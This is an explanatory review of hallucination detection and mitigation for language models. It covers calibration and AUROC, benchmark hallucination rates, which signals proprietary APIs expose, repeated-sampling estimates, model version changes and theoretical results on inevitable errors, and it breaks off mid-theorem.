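# Methods for detecting and reducing language-model hallucinations: which work on proprietary models and which carry guarantees

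## Hallucination, interventions and kinds of guarantee

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or if the source the model should be relying on does not support it. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, name health care, law and scientific research as fields where such errors do serious damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, note that even specialists in medicine and law have trouble spotting them.

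Researchers have built many methods for detecting or preventing these errors. The two most important questions when choosing one are what access to the model it needs and how far people can rely on it. Many of the strongest models are proprietary, so customers can use them only through the owner's interface and can't see the weights, the numbers set by training. Most customers get little besides text back, so they can't use a method that needs the weights, however well it performs. A few methods carry a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions, but most are supported only by good test scores.

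### False statements and unsupported statements

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, and the model wrongly names Queen Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce of Barcelona. In another, the user asks for a summary of a short text about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the model's summary calls the friend Lucas. A reader can catch this second error by comparing the summary with the text, without any outside knowledge.

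*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a designated source. A summary can be factual but unfaithful if it adds a correct date missing from the document, or faithful but false if it repeats the document's own mistake. A hospital whose chatbot answers from the hospital's guidelines can check faithfulness using only those guidelines, but the chatbot will inherit any mistakes they contain. Checking factuality requires an outside authority, and for many questions it is unclear which one to use.

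What counts as a hallucination is partly a matter of choice. Zhang and colleagues add a category for self-contradiction, such as an answer about the NBA commissioner that starts with Silver and switches to his predecessor, Stern. Most such answers contain a falsehood, since contradictory statements cannot both be true. Zhang and colleagues also count every unverifiable statement as a hallucination, while granting that others disagree. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for counting only confident errors, because a wrong answer does less harm when an honest "I am not sure" warns the user. They add that a hedge helps only if it tracks how uncertain the model is about that particular answer, so hedging everything would not prevent a model's errors from counting. The wider definition, which counts a false statement however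 the model phrases it, is easier to score because nobody has to judge how much hedging is enough.

### Where an intervention can act

An intervention is any method that detects hallucinations or makes them rarer or less harmful. Detection assigns a verdict or a score to an answer or to a single claim in it, where a claim is a statement small enough to check on its own. Mitigation changes what the model produces or what the user sees. (Lamba and colleagues reserve "mitigation" for repairs to existing text and call changes to data and training "prevention"; here, "mitigation" covers both.) Detection becomes mitigation when a rule withholds every low-scoring answer. Abstention means withholding an answer because it may be wrong, or declining to give one.

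In the earlier question about Afonso's mother, the first chance to prevent the error comes in training, when a developer can filter the data, penalise false outputs or reward the model for declining to answer when it does not know. Mostly, only whoever holds the weights can do this. During generation, any customer can add a genealogy of the Portuguese kings to the prompt. Changing how the model picks its tokens or altering its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token) generally takes deeper access.

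After the model answers, a separate procedure can check the answer, for example by asking the model the same question nine more times and counting how often it answers Urraca, or by looking the claim up in a reference work. Belikova and Rykov point out that methods which use only text can also be applied to closed models, but require extra model calls, document retrieval or repeated generation. Finally, a human reviewer can read every answer or only those that a detector has flagged. Human review is slow, and where a model's output feeds tools, a memory store or other AI agents, an early error can spread through the whole system before anyone reads the final result.

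### Calibration, discrimination and answer rate

Many interventions rely on a scorer, which is any function that gives an answer or claim a number meant to track whether it is correct. Scorers can be good in two different ways, which people often confuse.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. A scorer that assigns 0.6 to all ten answers has perfect calibration: among the answers with a score of 0.6, exactly 60% are right. It is also worthless for picking out the four errors. Yona and colleagues use this very case to show that calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of right answers, does not bring discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Now compare a scorer that sorts the same ten answers like this:

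| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 |

This scorer is also perfectly calibrated, since four out of five is 80% and two out of five is 40%. But unlike the scorer that always assigns 0.6, it gives some information about which answers are wrong. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Of the 6 × 4 = 24 possible pairs, the right answer scores higher in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. For the scorer that always assigns 0.6, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A scorer that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

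If the designer now lets through only the answers with a score of 0.8, the system answers five of the ten questions. Its answer rate, the share of questions on which it does not abstain, is 50%. One of the five answers is wrong, so the error rate among the answers given falls from 40% to 20%, but the system also withholds two right answers. The designer cannot do this with the constant scorer, because any threshold lets through either every answer or none.

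Scores can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If every right answer gets 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, a threshold between the two separates them perfectly, but a user who sees "98% sure" next to a false answer is badly misled. A designer who sets thresholds therefore needs discrimination, while a user who reads the scores also needs calibration. The example's 0.71 is close to the values found in practice. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found AUROCs clustering between 0.70 and 0.85, low enough that a system must discard many right answers to keep errors very rare.

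Developers make this trade-off too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so counting only right answers would make it look like an improvement even though its net score is slightly lower.

### How often current models hallucinate

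The most useful recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how a model responds when it lacks the answer, rather than how often users encounter false answers.

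As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads on accuracy, with 79% of questions right, and on net score, with 67. The 12-point gap implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, is therefore roughly 57%. At the low end, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, each have a hallucination rate of 4%, because they nearly always decline or answer in part when they lack the right answer. Whatever their accuracy, they are wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's figure. Fable still has the higher net score because it answers so many questions correctly.

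Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A low hallucination rate alone proves little, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, but it is a very small model that presumably holds few of the facts tested.

Progress over the past year has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the climb to 67, if anything, understates the gain.

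These questions are harder than those in everyday use, but models make errors on easy questions too. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, described Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how many easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A model fails a question if it gives even one wrong answer across many repetitions, so the remaining 7.6% measures inconsistency, not the share of answers that were false.

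Developers' own figures are harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the absolute rates overstate what ordinary users see. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always explain its evaluations properly in the card. The reported improvement is believable, but its size is not a sound basis for planning a deployment.

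AA-Omniscience tests recall without search, so the 4% and 57% figures do not give the rate for an assistant that can look things up. Web search supplies facts that a model lacks, but the model can still misreport the page it finds. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were frontier models a year ago, still hallucinated with web search on when the questions were difficult and concerned rarely documented facts. The same risk remains when the model is given the documents. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis now checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

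### Why detector scores from different benchmarks do not compare

Figures for detectors need at least as much care as figures for models. A detector's published score looks like a property of the detector, and Belikova and Rykov argue that it belongs to the detector and the benchmark together. They write the score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ as

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\big[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\big],\qquad \hat{\ell}=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big).$$

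Each benchmark example consists of an input $x$, a model's output $y$, some evidence $E$ and the correct label $\ell$. The detector uses $x$, $y$ and $E$ to produce a verdict. If the verdict isn't in the benchmark's format, the tester converts it (the step $\Pi$), for instance by applying a threshold or by merging verdicts on single claims into one verdict on the whole answer. A metric $\mu$ compares the result with the label, and the score $S$ is the average over all examples. This score can therefore change with the examples, labels, conversion or metric, even if the detector stays the same.

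Benchmarks differ in how they obtain errors and how they label them. Some collect errors that models made while doing the task normally. PsiloQA instead provokes errors by withholding the context needed to answer, and HaluEval uses hallucinated answers that were generated on purpose and then filtered. A detector that does well on such errors may have picked up traces of how they were produced. Some benchmarks label only whether a hallucination is present, while others label whether the text contradicts the source or merely adds to it.

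Scores also depend on the unit of scoring. If a tester splits an answer into five claims and one is wrong, the answer scores 80%, but splitting the correct parts into nine claims instead of four raises the score to 90%. For detectors that mark the incorrect span of text, Belikova and Rykov show the same prediction scoring from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence and on the metric paired with each.

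They also ran an experiment on 154 English examples in which several annotators had each marked the hallucinated passages. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's prediction and scored them against the other annotators' marks. In 376 cases, the held-out annotator had marked a narrower passage that lay entirely within the others' combined marks. For these cases, a metric that requires identical boundaries gave an average score of 0.032, and a metric of character overlap gave 0.605. Their own metric, which checks only whether the prediction lies inside the marked region, gave 1.000 by construction. They point out that it would also give a perfect score to a detector that marked a single character inside each error.

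The experiment covers one data set and one family of metrics, so it shows how far scores can diverge but not how often two detectors would swap ranks. Even so, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 on one benchmark is not necessarily better than a detector with 0.75 on another. Comparing them requires running both on the same examples, preferably ones that resemble the deployment, with the same conversion and metric.

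### A ladder of guarantees

A *benchmark result* is therefore the weakest kind of guarantee. For example, Yona and colleagues cite a finding that confidence scores for GPT-4 on medical questions reached an AUROC of 0.79 at best. This finding doesn't establish how well the same scores would work on other questions, with another model, or after the next update.

The next stronger kind of guarantee is a *property that holds at the optimum of training*. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer. The policy with the highest expected reward then answers only when its chance of being right is above 75%. (With chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-3(1-p)$ on average, which is positive exactly when $p>0.75$.) This theorem about the best possible policy doesn't guarantee that actual training gets anywhere near it, or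 that the behaviour persists on questions unlike the training questions.

The next level of guarantee, a *marginal finite-sample bound*, does not depend on how well training went. The designer sets aside a calibration set of labelled examples and uses it only to fix a threshold. A theorem then limits the error rate for a calibration set of that size. A typical bound states that if the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, the chance that the system releases a false claim in its answer is at most 10%. Exchangeable means that reordering the examples and the new case would not change their joint distribution. This assumption fails when users start asking different kinds of questions. Conformal prediction gives such bounds for any model and any scorer.

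"Marginal" means that the 10% is an average over all cases. If four fifths of the questions are routine and have an error rate of 5%, the remaining fifth can have an error rate of 30% and the bound still holds. The 10% is also an average over calibration sets. One designer's set may produce a threshold with a true error rate of 13% and another's a threshold with 7%, and neither designer can tell which they have.

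A *bound that holds with high probability over the calibration set* addresses that last problem. For example, it can guarantee with at least 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set that the chosen threshold has a long-run error rate of at most 10%. This requires a more cautious threshold or more labelled examples. For up to 5% of calibration sets, the error rate may still exceed 10%. The error rate is also still an average over questions, so it can be much higher on rare and difficult ones. The calibration examples must still represent the questions the system will receive. Neither kind of bound on released errors guarantees a useful system, since a system that always abstains releases no errors.

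A *logical guarantee relative to written rules* differs from the other kinds because it has no error rate. If a company has written its leave policy as formal rules, a checker can certify, without a calibration set, that the statement "an employee with two years of service may take twenty days" follows from those rules. The guarantee does not cover whether the rules match the company's actual policy, or whether the software correctly translated the English sentence into a formula. The method also needs rules to start from, so it cannot check a claim about who the mother of Afonso II was, which has to be looked up in records.

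## What proprietary model interfaces expose

A hallucination scorer can only use information that its designer can get through the model's interface. Several recent OpenAI and Google models expose less to customers than older ones did, so some methods developed on the older models no longer run on their successors.

### Three levels of access

To produce each token, a language model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

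$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at $T=1$ have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at $T=0.5$. A second setting, top_p, removes unlikely tokens before the model samples one. With top_p at 0.9, the system keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

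Suppose a model answering the question about Afonso II's mother gives Urraca a probability of 0.6 and Dulce 0.3 (treating each name as one token). A developer with black-box access sees only the name drawn. Grey-box access adds its log-probability, which for Urraca is ln 0.6, or −0.51. Some interfaces also return a few runners-up, which would show the developer that Dulce was a serious candidate. White-box access includes the weights and internal activations, so the developer can compute the whole distribution, train the model further or look for signs of error inside it. Outsiders have white-box access only to open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights.

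These levels describe only what a developer can read. Some providers also let customers change a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) without showing them the weights.

### Log-probabilities and sampling settings

According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top_p and returns no log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must drop all three options from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none", where reasoning is the text a model generates for itself before it answers. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which suggests that they still return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. Those log-probabilities would describe answers given without reasoning, which may be worse than the answers the developer wants to ship.

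Grey-box access can also break without notice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All the models returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more candidates per position caused server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Another developer later found that these requests worked again on GPT-5.4 but still failed on its mini version.

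OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship, among the models in its API (the interface through which software calls a model), but the rules in the GPT-6 guide name only earlier models. One test request would show whether GPT-6.2 returns log-probabilities. Without that test, it is safer to assume that GPT-6.2 is as closed as the first Astra.

In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting no log-probabilities from either model through either of Google's two interfaces, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply in the forum thread described this as intended behaviour for all 3.X models. That makes a temporary bug less likely, but the reply is weak evidence of Google's policy and does not cover Gemini 4. Anthropic's own interface returned no log-probabilities for any Claude model through 2025. A team building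 on Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 should therefore plan to receive only text unless testing shows that more is available.

### Fine-tuning and source citations

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on July 2 it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4.1 happens on January 14, 2027. OpenAI never offered fine-tuning for Astra, its flagship model; *GPT-6 Astra* lists it as unsupported. Customers therefore cannot train Astra to abstain when it lacks the answer.

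Other providers' managed fine-tuning has mostly covered older or smaller models. In 2025, Google Cloud offered it for Gemini 2.5 models, and Amazon Bedrock offered it for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. It may not be available for Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so a buyer should confirm availability for the specific model. An open-weight model is more dependable for a team that must train, because no provider can withdraw weights the team has already downloaded.

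Source citations are easier to get. Astra supports web search and search over uploaded files, and OpenAI's search tools attach links or file references to the answer. Google's search grounding links parts of an answer to web pages. Anthropic's citations feature, introduced in January 2025, returns a statement with the passage it cites from a document the developer supplied. The interface copies the passage from the document, so the model cannot invent the quotation. The passage may still fail to support the statement, and detecting that requires a separate check.

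### Probabilities from decision models

OpenAI does offer one kind of probability through its Decisions API, which became generally available on October 22, 2026. The API uses GPT-6 Luna to answer what OpenAI calls questions with bounded answers (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). The developer supplies text and a question, and the API can pick one of several options, rate the text against a rubric, or return a "predicate", an estimate of the probability that a condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). When Willison (*Release*, 2026) asked whether a photograph contained any mammals, the API returned a probability of 0.0.

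A developer could pass Astra's answer about Afonso's mother to this API and ask whether it is correct. The result would be Luna's estimate, which would not show how likely Astra was to give that answer. Luna is also a smaller and cheaper model, so it may be less accurate than Astra about Portuguese kings.

It is less clear how finely graded these probabilities are. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, relays a report from Willison that OpenAI's API and Jev, TypeSafe's rival decision model, return only 1.0 or 0.0 on yes/no questions, whereas Google's equivalent gave values such as 0.92. If that were always so, moving the threshold would change nothing. But Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, did tune thresholds for OpenAI's API. They ran six decision models on 100 apartment-leasing agent logs that people had labelled as passing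 or failing, and OpenAI's scores separated the two groups best. At suitable thresholds, it caught at least 80% of the failures, and at least 80% of the logs it flagged were real failures. Perhaps only easy questions, like the one about mammals, push the scores to the extremes. The test is small, and detecting a failed booking in a log is a different task from detecting a false claim.

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily calibrated. Calibration depends on the task, even for Google's decisions, which Choi and Yu (2026) advertise as calibrated in *Gemini Decisions API*. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort customers' messages into 77 categories. Jev's answers were right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. Rescaling the scores with a single number, fitted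 on 50 labelled messages, cut the calibration error by a third. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, quotes OpenAI's advice to set thresholds using labelled examples from the application itself.

### Estimating a probability by repeated calls

The most direct substitute for a missing probability is to ask the same question $n$ times and count how often each answer comes back. If an answer appears $k$ times, its estimated probability is $\hat p=k/n$. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that behaves well with few trials, is

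$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Suppose the model names Urraca in 8 of 10 calls. The estimate is 80%, and the interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the developer cannot even be confident that Urraca is the model's usual answer. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Even ten identical answers out of ten leave a lower limit of 72%.

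Halving the margin of error in an estimated probability takes about four times as many calls. Estimating a probability near 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 calls. At GPT-6.1 Sol's list price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including reasoning, costs 0.3 cents. For 10,000 questions a day, ten calls per question would cost $300 a day, and 250 would cost $7,500. For most applications, about ten calls per question is the realistic budget. That is enough to distinguish answers the model nearly always gives from answers it gives half the time, but not answers it gives 80% of the time from answers it gives 90% of the time.

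Repeated calls also measure something different from a log-probability. When a model reasons before answering, the chance that it gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ it might write:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

Repeated calls estimate the left-hand side. The log-probability of the final answer in a single run reflects only $P(a\mid x,r)$ for the reasoning sampled in that run. If half the runs reason their way to Urraca and half to Dulce, each run may give its chosen name a probability of almost 1. The log-probability would then be high in every run, while ten calls would reveal the split. Losing log-probabilities therefore matters less for reasoning models than it first seems.

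The count depends on settings the developer may not control. A low temperature makes the common answer look more common than it is at $T=1$, and a top_p cut-off can eliminate a rare answer. The developer also has to treat "Urraca" and "Queen Urraca of Castile" as the same answer, whereas log-probabilities apply to exact strings. The 80% in the example measures how consistently the model names Urraca as Afonso's mother. It does not directly measure whether that answer is correct, and here it is false.

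### Scoring the text with another model

A developer can also feed the question and the proprietary model's answer into an open-weight model and read off the probability that this second model gives to each token. For an answer of $m$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the average log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the second model's distribution and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The second model doesn't have to generate anything, so one pass over the text is enough. The developer also gets its internal activations, which makes white-box detectors usable on a proprietary model's output.

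The score reflects the probability that the second model assigns to the answer. If that model has never learned that Afonso's mother was Dulce, it may give the correct name a probability of 0.02 and flag a true answer. If both models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the scorer will miss it. Unusual phrasing also lowers the score of a correct answer. Since the provider usually withholds the full reasoning, the second model scores the conclusion without the steps that led to it. A designer should therefore test this scorer on answers from the proprietary model, because good results on the second model's own answers are little evidence of how well it catches another model's errors.

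### Reconstructing probabilities from partial output

When an interface returns only the top few probabilities, a developer can calculate the total probability of the remaining tokens but not how it is divided among them. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.1. The developer can therefore calculate only a range for measures such as entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. In this example, the entropy is 1.16 bits if a single token holds the remaining 0.1 and 2.82 bits if 100,000 tokens share it equally. A detector tuned on exact entropies may behave differently when given a value from one end of that range.

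Some interfaces have also let developers add a fixed bias $b$ to one token's raw score. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$. If the token then appears with probability $p'$, its original probability $p$ follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{-b}\,\frac{p'}{1-p'}.$$

A token with an original probability of 0.001 would appear about once in a thousand calls. With a bias of 5, it appears in about 13% of calls, so a hundred calls give a usable estimate. This method recovers the model's own probability rather than a proxy, but only for one token at a time, and only if the interface accepts the bias and the sampling settings are known. An interface that fixes or hides those settings rules out this method too.

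### Retired models and changing versions

A threshold on any of these signals is tuned to one version of one model, and providers replace versions often. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. These last two models do not reason before answering and return log-probabilities without any special setting, so their shutdown removes some of the fullest grey-box access OpenAI has offered. OpenAI's stated policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead. For preview models, notice can be as short as two weeks.

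A model's retirement comes with a date, but a model can also change while the developer's code stays the same if the code uses an alias, a name that the provider can point at a new version. OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest on May 28, 2026 and had moved it to a new version three times by October 7. The model behind a name that looks fixed can change too. On September 25, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept both names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Many providers offer dated versions, or snapshots, so that customers can avoid these changes, but the only snapshot OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Astra at its release was the undated model name.

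An update that makes a model more accurate can still make a threshold less reliable. Suppose a system releases an answer only if at least eight of ten repeated calls agree on it. On 1,000 test questions, the old version gets 750 right, and the rule releases 600 answers, of which 30 are wrong. The new version gets 800 right but also gives the same answer more consistently, including when it is wrong. The same rule now releases 850 answers, of which 85 are wrong, so the error rate among released answers doubles from 5% to 10%. A mathematical guarantee calibrated on the old version would not have prevented this, because the calibration examples are no longer exchangeable with the new answers.

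To catch such a change, a team can record the exact model name with every answer and recheck a labelled sample whenever the provider announces an update, and at regular intervals in case it doesn't. The sample has to be fairly large. Among 200 released answers, a 5% error rate produces 10 errors on average and a 10% rate produces 20. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more errors would do so about 4% of the time if the rate were still 5%, and about 86% of the time if it had doubled to 10%. Teams that ran such checks on OpenAI's Evals platform need to move them elsewhere, because OpenAI scheduled the platform to shut down on November 30, 2026.

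## What theory rules out

Even a developer with full access to a model's weights faces some limits on reducing hallucination. Researchers have proved several theorems about when models must produce false statements. The proofs are sound, but they mostly concern models that lack options a deployed system has, such as declining to answer or looking something up. They therefore don't establish that language models can never be reliable, as some readers conclude.

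### Every computable model errs somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that returns an output for every input string. They assume a ground truth $f$ that assigns exactly one right answer to every question. A model hallucinates on $f$ if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. They prove that for every computable model there is a computable $f$ on which it hallucinates.

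The proof is a diagonal argument. Number the questions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suppose that by stage $i$ the model has trained on the right answers to all questions before question $i$. The proof then chooses the right answer to question $i$ to be anything other than what the model says at stage $i$. With yes/no questions, the start of the construction might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
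|---|---|---|---|
| Model at stage 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Model at stage 1 | no | no | yes |
| Model at stage 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Ground truth $f$ | no | yes | no |

The model gets the next question wrong even though it has learned every answer it trained on. If questions have many possible answers, the proof can choose $f$ so that its answer to question $i$ differs from the model's answers at every stage up to $i$. The model at stage $k$ is then wrong on every question from $k$ onwards, and so on infinitely many questions. A similar construction gives a single $f$ on which every polynomial-time model makes errors, and all current language models run in polynomial time.

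The proof is weak because it builds $f$ specifically to make the model fail. It gives no reason to think that facts about Portuguese kings or a company's leave policy behave like $f$, and it gives no error rate. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the theorem but objects to its assumptions. Real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a model could in principle store every right answer. The theorem's definition of hallucination also counts "I don't know" as an error, because it differs from the one right answer.

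Xu and colleagues name some tasks that real models can't do. A model that runs in polynomial time can't write out all $2^n$ strings of length $n$ over a two-letter alphabet once $n$ is large. But it can truthfully say that the list is too long.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose users ask question number $i$ with probability $1/2^i$, counting from 1. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, yet users run into one only about once in a million questions.

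Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, in principle, enough training examples will very likely bring the chance of a wrong answer below any level the developer chooses. The examples must be drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the questions, and all must have acceptable answers. The theorem holds for any such distribution and for any ground truth, computable or not, that gives each question at least one acceptable answer.

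The proof uses a program that memorises the answers in its training set and returns an empty string for any other question. Since very long questions are rare, the developer can pick a length that few questions exceed. There are finitely many questions up to that length, so a large enough training set will contain nearly all the ones users are likely to ask.

"Large enough" is far beyond anything practical. For a 27-character alphabet and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula in the proof requires more than $10^{30}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the program only as a rebuttal. The program still shows that the diagonal argument can't explain why models hallucinate in practice, and that the causes must lie in the data or the algorithms.

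Bowen Xu accepts that errors can become rare when future questions resemble the training data, but argues that a general-purpose system will also encounter new situations, where generalising from experience can fail. This part of the argument is philosophical and does not establish an error rate.

### Facts that appear once in training

The next theorem, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), does give a rate for arbitrary facts. These are facts that nobody can infer from other facts, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions: the training documents are independent draws from one distribution, each contains at most one such fact, and all of them are true. They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones and that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

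Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in the text it learned from. This differs from calibration elsewhere, which concerns how often answers with a given confidence are right.

The argument starts from the chance that a new document contains a fact missing from the training data. To estimate it, pull one document at random out of the training set. Its fact is missing from the remaining documents exactly when it appeared only once, so the share of such one-off facts estimates the chance of meeting a new one. A calibrated model has to produce unseen statements about as often as new facts turn up. But it can't tell the few true unseen statements from the many false ones, so nearly everything new that it produces is false. With probability at least 99%, this gives

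$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\; m-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $m$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$.

If a million documents about lunches contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, and every fact has a million possible falsehoods, then $m$ is 20%, the third term is 0.03% and the last is 0.7%. A perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 19.3% of the lunch statements it generates. If its miscalibration is 15%, the bound drops to 4.3%.

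The bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, or on systematic facts such as sums. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to published articles usually appear in many places, so invented references need another explanation, such as limited model capacity. They also warn that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable, because later training can reduce hallucinations while worsening calibration.

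Giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumptions about unseen statements but drop calibration. Suppose at most $K$ statements are true and $|U|$ statements are absent from the training data. Any unseen statement is then true with probability at most $K/|U|$. If that ratio is one in a million, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's unseen output is false, weighted by how often the model produces each statement. In this setting, the only sure way to avoid hallucination is to never produce a statement absent from the training data.

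This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. But a model that has learned addition can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. Das and Srivastava also tested a setting that probably breaks their assumptions, training very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. People and language models then judged whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share that was new. Das and Srivastava leave open whether this pattern holds for modern models, which are far stronger. They suggest that feedback on outputs may let a model say new things with fewer errors.

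### Why generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. They turn a model into a judge of whether a statement is valid. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of errors picked uniformly at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's error rate on this test, then the share of the model's own output that is wrong satisfies

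$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a narrow measure of miscalibration, the difference between how often the judge accepts the model's output and how often it accepts the training text.

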